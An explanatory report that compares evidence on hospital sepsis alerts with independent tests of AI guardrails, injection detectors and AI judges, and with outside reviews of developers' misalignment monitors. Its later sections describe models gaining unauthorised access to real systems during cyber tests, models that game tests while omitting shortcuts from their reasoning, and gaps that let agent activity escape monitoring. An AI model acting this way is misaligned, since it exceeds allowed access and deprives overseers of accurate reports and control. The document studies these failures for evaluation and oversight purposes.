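The largest randomised trial here, SCREEN, also tested a simple rule. At five hospitals in Saudi Arabia, the software raised an alert when a ward patient had at least two of three signs: fast breathing, low blood pressure and an altered mental state. Critical Care Reviews summarises the results for 60,055 patients. The trial used a stepped-wedge design, in which every ward started with the alerts hidden and groups of wards switched to visible alerts one at a time, in random order. This design suits hospitals that intend to install an alert everywhere, but most of the patients with visible alerts come from later in the trial as a result.

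The trial ran from October 2019 to July 2021, so the COVID-19 pandemic changed who was in hospital while it was under way. Of the patients on wards with visible alerts, 11.8% had COVID-19 on admission, compared with 5.2% of the others. The share who died in hospital within 90 days was almost the same, at 3.2% with visible alerts and 3.1% without. After the researchers adjusted for time period and ward, visible alerts were associated with a 15% lower risk of death (95% confidence interval 7% to 23%). Some adjustment was necessary, but the estimated benefit appears only after it, and so depends on how well the statistical model captured the changes in patients.

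SCREEN also found possible harms. After adjustment, patients on wards with visible alerts had 30% higher odds of a new *C. difficile* infection, a bowel infection that antibiotics can trigger, and 20% higher odds of starting dialysis or similar treatment. Accuracy studies cannot detect this kind of effect. MetroHealth found no increase in *C. difficile*, but with only 598 patients it could easily have missed one.

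A more sophisticated alert did not measurably help children. *Clinical Decision Support for Septic Shock in the Emergency Department* (2025) reports a stepped-wedge trial in four children's emergency departments in Colorado. The alert used machine learning to identify children likely to develop septic shock, a dangerous fall in blood flow, so that more of them could be treated before it began. According to a review of such studies, *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions*, the share who got the treatment was practically identical with and without the alert, at 39.0% and 38.9%. The alert also had no material effect on shock or on the time to antibiotics.

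The University of Colorado School of Medicine's *3 Qs for QI* (2025) explains that the institutions that tested the Colorado model also developed it. Their trial shows that developers sometimes publish disappointing results about their own work, and that local development does not guarantee a benefit. A Thai trial had a better outcome, according to the 2025 review of emergency alerts. In that trial, 68% of sepsis patients got antibiotics within an hour when staff had a machine-learning alert, compared with about 60% under standard care.

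Hospitals that have already switched on an alert for everyone can still estimate its effect by comparing patients just above the threshold with those just below it. The two groups are nearly alike, but only the first triggers an alert. Gallo and colleagues, whose study appears in the same review as the Colorado trial, used this method on Epic's deterioration model, one of the models for which Epic's accuracy figure held up. Scores above the threshold prompted a short meeting between nurse and doctor. Among patients near the threshold, this lowered the share who needed escalated care by 10.4 percentage points. The method doesn't estimate the effect for patients with much higher scores, who may be so obviously ill that the meeting adds nothing.

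### TREWS and the San Diego study

Two of the best-known favourable results come from non-randomised studies co-written by the software's developers. The first concerns TREWS, a sepsis alert from Johns Hopkins University. In 2022, Adams and colleagues reported that patients at five hospitals had fewer deaths, less organ failure and shorter stays when a clinician confirmed the alert.

That comparison is between patients whose alerts got different responses, not between patients with and without an alert. Clinicians may respond faster when a ward is quiet, and patients on quiet wards may do better for other reasons. Staff may also respond fastest to the sickest patients, who are more likely to die, which would bias the comparison in the other direction. The researchers can adjust for recorded differences in illness, but not for everything a doctor notices at the bedside.

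The second study concerns COMPOSER, a neural network that the University of California San Diego installed in two emergency departments in December 2022. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care and survival* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) reports a 17% relative fall in deaths among patients with sepsis. The four people who introduced COMPOSER in *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say "I don't know"* (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021) also worked on this study.

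The 17% fall is relative to a forecast death rate. In-hospital deaths among sepsis patients fell from 10.3% before the alert to 9.5% in the five months after it. That is a relative fall of about 8%, small enough to be chance. Boussina and colleagues used the earlier data to estimate that the rate without the alert would have been 11.4% (95% interval 9.8% to 13.0%), accounting for the season, COVID-19 and how ill patients were. The actual rate was just below that interval. It is reasonable to expect a higher rate from December to April, because sepsis outcomes tend to be worse in winter. But no hospital without the alert was available to test the forecast, and only one of the two departments had a significant fall.

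The death rate may instead have fallen because more patients were counted as having sepsis. The two departments recorded about 7.2 sepsis patients a day before the alert and 7.9 after it, while deaths stayed at roughly 0.75 a day. The study counted patients as having sepsis only if doctors took a blood culture and gave at least four days of antibiotics. If the alert led doctors to treat more people with milder infections, the death rate among these patients would have fallen even if the alert saved no lives. However, patients' typical organ-failure scores and lactate levels were the same in both periods, and without the alert, daily deaths might have risen over the winter.

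The claimed benefit is also large for the number of alerts. The forecast implies 22 additional survivors, but nurses received only about 1,100 alerts in total. In earlier work, about 20% of the model's alerts were correct. If the same was true here, the alerts reached about 225 patients with sepsis, of whom about 26 would have died at the forecast death rate. It is hard to believe that the alerts prevented 22 of those 26 deaths. The benefit would be more plausible if the live alerts were correct more often or reached unusually sick patients, and either may have happened. Boussina and colleagues also suggest that introducing the alert may have made staff more aware of sepsis in general, in which case the effect could fade.

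Patients got antibiotics sooner when the nurse answered an alert with "Will notify MD immediately". But the association was almost as strong when the nurse answered that treatment was already under way, and then the alert is very unlikely to have been the reason. Nurses were probably recognising the patients who most obviously had sepsis.

### How often staff respond to alerts

Measured response rates differ widely between hospitals. At the low end, staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of alerts from Epic's sepsis model in 2023, according to *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, which attributes this to alert fatigue and workload. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* reports the responses to 31,591 TREWS alerts over two years.

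| Alert | Recorded response |
|---|---|
| Epic's sepsis model, one health system | Staff acknowledged 13% of alerts |
| Simple rule in SCREEN | Nurses acknowledged alerts for 73% of flagged patients, doctors for 72% |
| TREWS | Clinicians evaluated 89% of alerts, 53% within an hour |
| COMPOSER | Nurses answered 94% of alerts |

The two alerts with the highest response rates interrupted staff less often or were correct more often. TREWS raised an alert in about 7% of patient encounters, compared with 18% of hospitalisations for Epic's model at Michigan, and clinicians confirmed sepsis in 38% of the TREWS alerts they evaluated. Nurses using COMPOSER each saw fewer than two alerts a month. After each response, the software muted further alerts about that patient for 8 to 12 hours, and the response rate held steady for the five months of the study. Both hospital groups had also put years of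 work into introducing the software, so the low number of alerts may not be the only reason staff paid attention.

Nurses may acknowledge an alert without acting on it. In SCREEN, they acknowledged alerts for nearly three quarters of flagged patients, but only 14% of flagged patients had a lactate test within 12 hours, compared with 10% when the alerts were hidden. Alerts were also a poor way to teach nurses at one hospital, where researchers attached short lessons about sepsis to the alerts. The alert fired more than 30,000 times, and nurses opened the lessons 30 times.

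It may matter who receives the alert. A trial at NewYork-Presbyterian randomly assigned patients to have their SIRS alerts sent to nurses, to doctors and other prescribers, to both or to nobody (registry entry reproduced in Syfrah, 2023). It planned to enrol 12,284 patients and finished in July 2024. Another trial will test a commercial sepsis score whose alerts let nurses choose whether to call in a critical care team. According to Tundra Space's *CCAT Hospital-Onset Sepsis Systematic Detection and Structured Interventions*, it was due to run from October 2026 until the end of 2027.

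### Changes in accuracy after installation

A favourable trial result can go out of date through drift, a change in a model's performance that occurs because patients or medical practice have changed since its developers collected their data. In SCREEN, the share of COVID-19 patients doubled, which shows how quickly a hospital's population can change. Epic's first model had fixed weights, so it could not adapt to such changes.

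The Michigan studies provide little information about how much accuracy the model lost. Its AUROC was 0.63 in data ending in October 2019 and 0.62 in data running to December 2020, but most of the longer period came before the pandemic, so the second figure could hide a drop in 2020. Even with a stable AUROC, false alarms could increase sharply if a new illness raised everyone's score.

San Diego set up checks for drift when it installed COMPOSER. A dashboard tracks the typical value of every input, such as a blood test result, and warns staff if it moves outside the range in the training data. The team also calculates the model's sensitivity and PPV biweekly and will retrain it if either falls too far, which had not happened when the study was published. As in the tests of Epic's models, live alerts can inflate these figures by prompting clinicians to place orders that count toward the definition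 of sepsis. A hospital could avoid this by hiding a small random share of alerts, but it would have to justify treating those patients without them.

As a further safeguard, COMPOSER labels a case "indeterminate" and gives no risk score when the patient's data look too unlike the training data. This should reduce false alarms when an unfamiliar illness arrives, but the hospital then needs to track how many patients go without a score. If that number grows, the PPV could stay the same while the alert covers fewer of the patients who need it.

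## Independent tests of AI guardrails and AI detectors

Almost all independent evidence on guardrails comes from benchmarks. Researchers assemble a set of texts, label each one as harmful or harmless, run the product on them and count its mistakes. The accuracy studies of Epic's models worked similarly, but they included every eligible patient over a set period, whereas benchmark researchers choose or write the cases themselves.

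### How researchers build a benchmark

The researchers start with a harm taxonomy, a list of the kinds of content that count as harmful, which plays the same part as the definition of sepsis in a clinical test. In *BELLS-O*, Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026) tested 33 systems from 17 developers using 11 categories, including self-harm, cyberattacks and privacy violations. For filters that screen users' requests, they collected 100 harmful prompts per category and 300 harmless ones. In most categories, they wrote 30 of the harmful prompts themselves, took 40 from existing datasets and generated 30 with a language model. Two of the researchers approved every prompt, and they left out borderline ones.

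Researchers report sensitivity (often called recall or detection rate), the false positive rate (the share of harmless items flagged, or 1 − specificity), accuracy, or F1, the harmonic mean of PPV and sensitivity.

Leaving out borderline prompts makes the labels more reliable but the test easier, much as including patients with minor complaints made sepsis models look better. Nearly four in five prompts in *BELLS-O* are harmful, so PPV and F1 on this set would be far higher than in ordinary use. Waibl and colleagues avoid that problem by reporting the detection rate and the false positive rate separately.

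### Familiar and unfamiliar data

Developers often test a detector on examples held back from the same datasets they used to train it. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) measured how much this inflates the results. Fomin, who works for the security company Zenity, pooled 18 datasets containing about 105,000 texts, 47% of them malicious. The detectors were logistic regressions on a language model's internal activations, the same general design as the first stage of Anthropic's system.

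Fomin tested the detectors in two ways. One used test texts from the same datasets as the training texts. The other, called leave-one-dataset-out, involved training a detector on every dataset except one, testing it on the one left out, and repeating this for each dataset.

| Model whose activations the detector reads | AUROC, familiar datasets | AUROC, held-out datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
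| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

The Llama detector ranked a harmless text above a malicious one in about 4 of every 1,000 comparisons on familiar datasets and 88 of every 1,000 on held-out datasets.

One likely reason is that a detector can learn to recognise the dataset instead of the attack. Eleven of the 17 sources (Fomin merged two of the 18) contained only malicious texts or only harmless ones. If every office email in the training data is harmless, a detector can score well by learning to recognise office emails. A separate classifier identified a text's source dataset with 96.6% accuracy. Fomin does not attribute the whole drop to such shortcuts, because disabling the 14 shortcuts identified in the analysis barely changed the AUROC. Seven standard remedies also failed to close the gap.

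The drop of about 0.08 to 0.17 is similar to or larger than the 0.05 to 0.1 often seen when researchers test kidney-injury models on outside data. But holding out a dataset can be a harsher test than trying a model at another hospital, because it may remove the only examples of one kind of attack from training.

False alarms also depended heavily on the type of text. At the same threshold, the Llama detector flagged 0.4% of one collection of harmless questions and instructions but 17.4% of a collection of office emails. It had not trained on either collection. A company that screens email could therefore get more than 40 times as many false alarms per message as one that runs a question-answering service.

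Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, tested lightweight classifiers that rely on how often words and character sequences appear. On familiar sources, the best came within one point of a fine-tuned language model's F1. On five held-out sources, F1 fell below 0.43 for all of the lightweight classifiers. Attacks made up 97% of the held-out test set, so a detector that flagged everything would have scored about 0.98.

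Young (2025) tested ten open guard models in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*. The model with the best overall accuracy scored 91.0% on prompts from public datasets but only 33.8% on 145 new prompts. Another model's accuracy fell by only 6.5 points between the two sets.

A good score on public data is hard to interpret unless the tester knows whether the developer trained on that data, and for a closed product only the vendor has that information.

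### Other languages

*SEA-SafeguardBench* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2025) tested guardrails in English and seven Southeast Asian languages. For the general part of the benchmark, fluent speakers corrected machine translations of 600 items from three public English datasets. The table shows the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) for prompts, where 100 is perfect and random guessing would score about 50, because roughly half of the prompts are harmful.

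| Guardrail | English | Southeast Asian languages |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B (open) | 94.1 | 90.6 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B (open) | 93.9 | 90.4 |
| OpenAI Moderation (closed) | 88.0 | 78.3 |
| Lakera Guard (closed) | 82.4 | 72.6 |
| Azure AI Content Safety (closed) | 80.0 | 74.5 |
| Google Model Armor (closed) | 79.1 | 72.5 |

Every product scored lower outside English, and the closed products' scores fell more than those of these two open models. The comparison between languages is sound because the prompts are the same, but the comparison between open and closed products is less reliable. Some closed products return only a few severity levels, which Tasawong and colleagues had to convert into numbers, and a coarse scale can lower AUPRC. The developers of the open models may also have trained on the public datasets. Bias towards a sponsor is less of a worry because, although two of the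 five authors were at Google, Google's product had the lowest English score in the table.

Scores fell by about 36 points, in both English and the local languages, on requests for content that might break local taboos. Tasawong and colleagues attribute this to poor cultural knowledge, but part of the fall may come from the labels. Four annotators voted on each item, and they sometimes disagreed, for instance about whether it was safe to criticise Thailand's royal family. When there was no clear majority, the researchers labelled the item "sensitive", and they counted sensitive prompts as safe. This probably left fewer prompts labelled harmful, which tends to lower AUPRC.

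A guardrail's scores can also depend on the language of its instructions. Pakzad reports that guardrails gave different scores when the same policy was written in English and in Farsi.

### AI agents

A monitor for an AI agent may have to read tool calls, retrieved documents and messages between agents as well as a user's request. Fomin ran Meta's Llama Guard on several kinds of malicious text. It caught 97.4% of openly harmful requests but 27.4% of instructions planted in material for an agent to read. Meta built Llama Guard for conversations, so the lower figure does not contradict a claim about openly harmful requests, but a buyer who saw only the higher figure might expect similar protection for an agent. Neither Llama Guard nor Meta's PromptGuard 2 could process the descriptions of tools that agents use, so Fomin could not test them on that part of the benchmark.

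An alternative is to ask a general-purpose language model whether a text is malicious. Fomin found that, across four wordings of the question, the same model caught between 11% and 93% of the planted instructions, with false alarm rates from 1.4% to 18.9%. A published figure for such a monitor therefore applies only to the model and wording tested.

In *UNIGUARD*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) examined confidence scores, which operators can use to decide whether to block something, let it through or send it to a person. They grouped verdicts by stated confidence and compared each group's average confidence with its share of correct verdicts. The average gap, called the expected calibration error, exceeded 30 percentage points on at least one unfamiliar format for every public guard model they tested. With a gap that large, a monitor might be 95% confident on average but right only 65% of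 the time, and few of its mistakes would reach a human reviewer.

Pham and colleagues were promoting their own model, so they had reason to choose formats on which other models do badly. Their results also suggest that training can partly fix the problem. They rewrote 1,000 safety cases as requests, conversations and agent logs, and trained a small version of Qwen3Guard on them. Its F1 score on a separate set of agent logs rose by about 57 points, so it must have started below 44 out of 100.

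### AI judges and human labels

Many safety tests use a language model, called a judge, to decide whether another model's reply is harmful, so the judge's errors become errors in the test results. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four judges with 6,642 human labels. The researchers labelled 2,370 replies themselves and hired contractors to label the other 4,272. They checked 90 of the contractors' assignments and agreed with 95% of the verdicts.

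On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, the judges were right slightly more than half the time. One judge's AUROC on replies from a Llama model ranged from 0.48 to 0.64, depending on how the researchers produced the replies, so changing its threshold would not have made it accurate. Combining the judges did not solve the problem either, because on some topics nearly all of them agreed with one another but not with the humans.

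The "coin flip" result comes from a difficult selection of cases. To save effort, the researchers labelled only replies that a fifth judge had flagged as harmful. This excluded plain refusals, which make up most replies and which any judge should recognise. It is like testing a sepsis model only on patients whom another sepsis model has flagged. Accuracy over all replies would almost certainly be much higher. The study also cannot show how often the judges miss harmful replies that the fifth judge missed too.

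Humans rated as harmful 1,437 of the 6,642 replies that the fifth judge flagged, a PPV of 22% in this sample. Anyone who used these flags to count how often a model misbehaves would have counted mostly false alarms.

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested seven judges in *Who Judges the Judges?*, using a benchmark of 37,660 Chinese question-and-answer records. On the harder questions, which the researchers had rewritten to disguise their intent, no judge had both the highest sensitivity and the lowest false positive rate. Yang and several colleagues work for the Chinese AI company iFLYTEK or for SparkShield. A panel of language models produced the initial reference labels, and three human experts then checked samples without seeing the models' verdicts. In unchecked records, an error shared by the panel and a judge would count as correct.

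### Closed commercial guardrails

Few independent tests cover closed guardrails. At least four comparisons from 2025 and 2026 include some, but in three of them closed products make up only one of five, four of 19 and four of 15 specialised guardrails. Those products come from only five companies: Amazon, Google, Lakera, Microsoft and OpenAI. All four comparisons include open guard models, and several other teams, including Young's, tested only open models.

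*Poly-Guard* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which tested 19 guardrails, is the most detailed study. The researchers collected more than 150 policy documents from eight fields, such as finance, law and social media, and extracted over 1,000 rules. For each rule, they had language models write texts that broke it and harmless texts on the same topic. The table shows sensitivity for some of the products.

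| Guardrail | Messaging and posting platforms | Finance | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azure AI Content Safety (closed) | 13% | 0% | 2% |
| OpenAI's newer moderation tool (closed) | 15% | 9% | 47% |
| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails (closed) | 28% | 53% | 80% |
| Llama Guard 4 (open) | 55% | 61% | 76% |
| Granite Guardian 3B (open) | 82% | 86% | 90% |

Azure's zero for finance does not contradict Microsoft's claims, because Microsoft sells the product to detect hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, and most financial fraud involves none of these. But a bank could install the product and have no protection against requests for help with fraud. The 13% on messaging platforms is more worrying because those platforms' rules overlap more with Microsoft's categories.

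Granite Guardian's high sensitivity came with many false alarms. Its F1 on messaging platforms was 0.71, which implies that roughly 37% of its flags there were wrong, even though the researchers had tried to balance harmful and harmless texts. A product with a higher threshold for flagging would miss more harmful texts but interrupt fewer users. Customers can adjust the closed products, so these results reflect the settings that Kang and colleagues chose. Some of the researchers work for the AI security company Virtue AI, which made none of the 19 guardrails tested.

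*The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn, 2025) tested five specialised guardrails, of which only Lakera Guard was closed. Lakera Guard caught about two thirds of plainly worded harmful requests and flagged 10% of harmless ones. GPT-4, when asked whether a request was harmful, caught 87% and flagged 1.5%, but it had an advantage because the researchers had used it to help label the data. (The main results table gives Lakera Guard's figure for plain requests as 78%, but the breakdown by type of harm averages 66.5%, which matches the table's figure for disguised requests, so the two column headings appear to be swapped.)

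Specialised guardrails did much better a year later in *BELLS-O*, a successor benchmark that Mariaccia also worked on. The best of them detected 93% to 96% of harmful content, as much as the best general-purpose models, and the typical specialised guardrail ran about five times faster. General-purpose models still did better on most tests with disguised requests. As with Epic's redesigned sepsis model, some of the improvement may come from changes to the test, since the second benchmark used new prompts and excluded borderline ones.

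Vendors also publish comparisons. Waibl and colleagues cite the AI Guardrails Index, which covers 24 systems. The company behind the index chose the test, and its own products top most of the categories, though they may deserve that rank.

Anyone with an account can in principle test a closed guardrail, but there are practical obstacles. *A Coin Flip for Safety* excluded closed models partly because sending them harmful text often led to account suspensions, and partly because companies update or withdraw these models without notice, which makes results hard to reproduce. Testers also have to check whether the vendor's terms of service allow them to run the test and publish the results. Monitors that developers run only around their own models are even harder to access, and both BELLS studies had to leave them out.

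### From a benchmark to live traffic

Suppose a guardrail catches 95% of harmful requests and flags 1% of harmless ones. On the 1,100 harmful and 300 harmless prompts in *BELLS-O*, it would raise 1,045 correct flags and 3 false ones, a PPV of 99.7%. On a live service where one request in 1,000 is harmful, it would raise 950 correct flags and 9,990 false ones per million requests, a PPV of about 9%.

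Three hundred harmless prompts are also too few to measure a false alarm rate as low as a busy service needs. One false alarm in 300 is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.01% to 1.8%, or roughly 100 to 18,000 false alarms per million harmless requests.

A silent trial on the buyer's own traffic would solve this part of the problem, because the buyer could count the flags and have people check a sample of them. It would be much less useful for finding missed cases. In the example, about one in 20,000 unflagged requests is harmful, so reviewers would need to read about 20,000 requests to find one. Benchmarks remain the practical way to estimate sensitivity, provided their harmful prompts resemble those real users send.

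That condition is difficult to check. Fomin warns that even a leave-one-dataset-out test may overestimate or underestimate performance if the datasets do not represent live traffic, and that it does not measure how well a detector works against people who adapt to it. Unlike a patient with sepsis, who does not try to avoid an alert, a user whose request is blocked can rephrase it. Many benchmarks test only single messages, so they omit these second attempts.

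A benchmark also cannot measure whether a guardrail prevents harm. In the terms used earlier for hospital alerts, it measures how many true cases the guardrail flags. It does not measure whether the model would have refused anyway, whether reviewers act on the flags, or whether the user gets the same help elsewhere.

### Workado's AI-text detector

The benchmarks compare guardrails with one another, but they do not check a seller's advertised accuracy the way the Michigan study checked Epic's. The closest consumer case involves a different product, software that detects AI-written text. In 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against deceptive advertising, brought a case against Workado, whose detector cost $49 a month for unlimited use.

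According to the FTC's complaint *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*, the company advertised that its detector could tell human from AI-written text with 98.3% accuracy. Students in Norway had built the underlying model for an undergraduate thesis and released it publicly. They had trained it on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT, and the 98.3% came from their tests on academic text. Workado sold the detector mainly for marketing copy and other everyday writing, but did not test it on either.

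The students tested the model on a mix of human and AI-written text that was not academic. Its best accuracy was 74.5%, and it caught 53.2% of the AI-written texts. These results were public, but customers had little reason to look for tests of an academic model, because Workado told them the detector had been trained on blog posts and Wikipedia entries.

The FTC's announcement contrasts the claimed 98% accuracy with a tested accuracy of 53% and likens the product to a coin toss. This makes the detector sound worse than it was, because the 53% is its sensitivity, the share of AI-written texts it flagged. If half of the texts were human-written, and the 74.5% accuracy and 53.2% sensitivity come from the same test, the model correctly left about 96% of human texts unflagged. A coin toss would have flagged half of them. The difference matters to students who might be wrongly accused of cheating.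 The announcement also calls the testing independent. The model's own developers did the testing, though they had no stake in Workado's sales.

Workado's figure, like Epic's, may have been an accurate measurement on data unlike the customer's. The company settled and, CyberScoop reported, did not formally acknowledge wrongdoing. The FTC's final order bars Workado from advertising the accuracy of its AI detectors without reliable evidence.

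## Outside reviews of AI developers' own monitors

Benchmark researchers cannot test the monitors that AI developers run only on their own systems. Outsiders learn about those monitors mostly from the developers and from external reviews. In these reviews, an outside body reads a developer's safety case (a written argument that the risk from its models is acceptably low) and judges whether the evidence supports it. The reviewers may see confidential material, but they usually don't run the monitor on labelled cases, so they produce an expert opinion without a sensitivity or PPV to compare with the developer's figures.

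In October 2026 METR, a non-profit that assesses the abilities and risks of advanced AI models, published such a review of Anthropic. METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but had little confidence in the company's monitoring.

### Anthropic's safety case

In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July 15, 2026. A misaligned model pursues aims its developer did not intend, and might, for instance, sabotage safety research inside the company.

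Anthropic's argument has eight main claims, including that its models are unlikely to be very good at acting covertly, that the misalignment it knows about should do little harm, and that undetected severe misalignment is unlikely. Anthropic also argues that safeguards would probably stop a model that did try to cause a catastrophe. Some of these safeguards, such as blocking classifiers, act in real time. Others review records of what models did inside the company, which can limit reversible damage but cannot prevent irreversible damage.

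The argument can be simplified to a product of three chances:

risk = chance that a model attempts serious harm × chance that it could succeed without safeguards × chance that the safeguards fail

Suppose the three chances are 10%, 1% and 50%, which makes the risk 0.05%. Without any safeguards it would be 0.1%, which is still low, so a low total is little evidence that the safeguards work. If a more capable model had a 50% chance of succeeding instead of 1%, the risk with the same safeguards would be 2.5%. The safeguards would probably fail more often too, because a more capable model should be harder to catch. These numbers are invented, but METR used the same reasoning to reach its verdict.

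### Why METR agreed that the risk was low

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was low. They attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and less to safeguards or alignment training. They did not think the report's methods would reliably have detected a higher risk. A finding of low risk is weak evidence if the method would probably have produced it even when the risk was higher.

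According to the journalist 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, Anthropic used a benchmark of covert capabilities to estimate whether its models could get past its internal monitoring. METR considered the benchmark a poor substitute for testing the monitoring itself, because the benchmark left out some kinds of behaviour that later appeared in real incidents. Epic's first sepsis label, which relied on billing, had a similar weakness.

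METR also pointed out that in some later incidents, a model was severely misaligned only in particular situations, which Anthropic had argued was unlikely. These incidents weakened the argument that other such cases were unlikely.

The confidential version of the report gave examples of worrying model behaviour and described how the monitoring had responded. After reading them, Jurkovic and colleagues concluded that the monitoring was weaker than public evidence suggested. They also raised their estimate of the risk from two of the ways a model might sabotage safety-related research.

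Anthropic may have had good reasons to withhold the examples, such as preventing misuse. But without them, its monitoring looked better to the public than to experts who had seen them, much as a clinical product looks better when its failures go unpublished. The public cannot tell how many examples there were, or whether other experts would have found them as worrying. A few examples can prove that a monitor sometimes fails, but even the reviewers could not calculate an error rate from them, because that requires a representative sample of cases.

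The review was also narrower than its conclusions might suggest. Jurkovic and colleagues call it "relatively lightweight" and say it was based solely on Anthropic's internal report. They recommended that Anthropic publish four of the items it had withheld, and that people test the whole monitoring system by trying to defeat it, since monitoring fails if nobody reads the alerts, even when the classifier works well.

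Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. Its comments on the draft led METR to clarify some wording and improve the method of an experiment, but not to change any conclusion.

### Activity that monitors never check

METR also examined a monitoring system more directly in a pilot exercise at OpenAI, described in Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026). Its researchers estimated how much of the company's internal AI agent activity was monitored and assessed whether agents could in principle get around the system. They found several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI says it has fixed all those that affected its production safeguards, but METR has not checked the fixes.

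METR estimated that only 75% to 94% of internal agent traffic was eligible for monitoring, counting models at least as powerful as GPT-5.5. A benchmark would not reveal this gap, because it tests a monitor only on the texts that researchers give it. In use:

overall sensitivity = share of activity checked × sensitivity on what is checked

If harmful actions are spread evenly across monitored and unmonitored traffic, a monitor that catches 90% of those it reads would catch about 68% overall at the lower estimate and 85% at the higher one. The excluded patients in the four-system sepsis study had the same effect on sensitivity. The overall rate would be lower if harmful actions were more common in the unmonitored traffic.

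In its risk report, Anthropic disclosed a larger gap. Its blocking classifiers for biological weapons did not run on chats with contractors from May 2025 until April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Most news coverage focused on Anthropic raising its estimate of misalignment risk from very low to low, but The Next Web considered the classifier gap more serious. Contractors may be less likely than anonymous users to seek help with biological weapons. Still, the classifiers' sensitivity on those chats was zero, regardless of their performance in tests.

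A request from outside reviewers helped reveal another omission. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had given them access. Anthropic had found the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that this search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident. Staff discovered the missing set in August while gathering material for METR.

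Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts in two stages. The first stage filtered for signs of internet access and left 9.2 million, about 2%, for Claude to review in the second. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe.

This is reassuring about the number of incidents, but it is weaker evidence that the search method is reliable. A search that finds all four known cases could still have a true sensitivity as low as about 40%, and Anthropic already knew about these four when it ran the search. Claude was also reviewing other Claude models, so it might have overlooked the same things they did. People could check for missed incidents by reading a random sample of the transcripts Claude cleared, but they would need a very large sample to find a rare incident.

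### Monitors that read a model's reasoning

Training can undermine a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning. This can happen if a developer penalises the model whenever its reasoning mentions taking a shortcut, such as gaming a test instead of solving the task.

Training pushes a model towards whatever earns a better score. A model can avoid a penalty on its written reasoning by taking fewer shortcuts or by taking them without writing about them, and both improve its score equally.

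The invented numbers below show what could happen to a monitor that can catch only the shortcuts a model openly discusses:

| | Before the penalty | After the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts discussed in the reasoning | 90 | 30 |
| Shortcuts not mentioned | 10 | 30 |
| All shortcuts | 100 | 60 |
| Highest possible sensitivity | 90% | 50% |

In this example the model takes fewer shortcuts, but the monitor's alerts fall by more than the shortcuts do, and the number of shortcuts the model leaves out of its reasoning triples. A developer that judged its progress by counting alerts would see the most improvement just as its monitor was getting worse. To count the unmentioned shortcuts, the developer would need a way to recognise them that didn't rely on the model's own account. An outside reviewer who had only the model's reasoning would miss them.

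Even if a developer avoids such penalties, a model's reasoning may not stay informative. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), draws on the institute's tests of models before release and reports that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

Lindsey's recommended alternative, monitoring a model's internal activity, also has limits. Anthropic's interpretability team finds it increasingly practical to translate that activity into text, and some of the company's production monitors are based on tools that do this. In the December 2026 update on the team's priorities, Lindsey wrote that the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

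An admission like this is more credible than a favourable figure, because the company has little to gain from understating how well its own tools work. But readers can't calculate the number of missed cases from "not yet reliable enough". Published figures from live use can also be incomplete. Anthropic's silent trial of its classifiers, for example, did not show how many harmful exchanges passed unflagged, and METR's estimate for OpenAI measures coverage rather than an error rate.

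### What reviewers may see and publish

The developer decides how much outside reviewers see and usually has some control over what they publish. Four reviews of Anthropic's models or risk reports in 2026 show how much these terms vary. One is the misalignment review. In another, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5.1's ability to do AI research before the model was released. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, reviewed the chemical and biological section of an earlier risk report, as 春夏冬 describes.

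| Review | Material provided by Anthropic | Anthropic's rights over the text |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment (Jurkovic and colleagues) | The internal risk report | Veto or redact any part |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 (METR) | Scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, an interview and 10 working days of access to the model | Review and edit the summary |
| Acceleration of AI research (METR) | The private risk report and extensive other data | Redact any non-public information |
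| Chemical and biological risk (SecureBio, in 春夏冬) | The unredacted report, 110 extra pages and answers to more than 70 questions | Veto or redact |

Better access did not always give the public more evidence. In the assessment of AI research, METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redacted information was confidential and could help other AI developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose the redactions and say whether its findings depended on the redacted material, so readers at least know how much they have to take on trust.

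Some reviews are less heavily redacted. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR stated that, except where the report noted otherwise, no redacted information from these companies was important to its conclusions.

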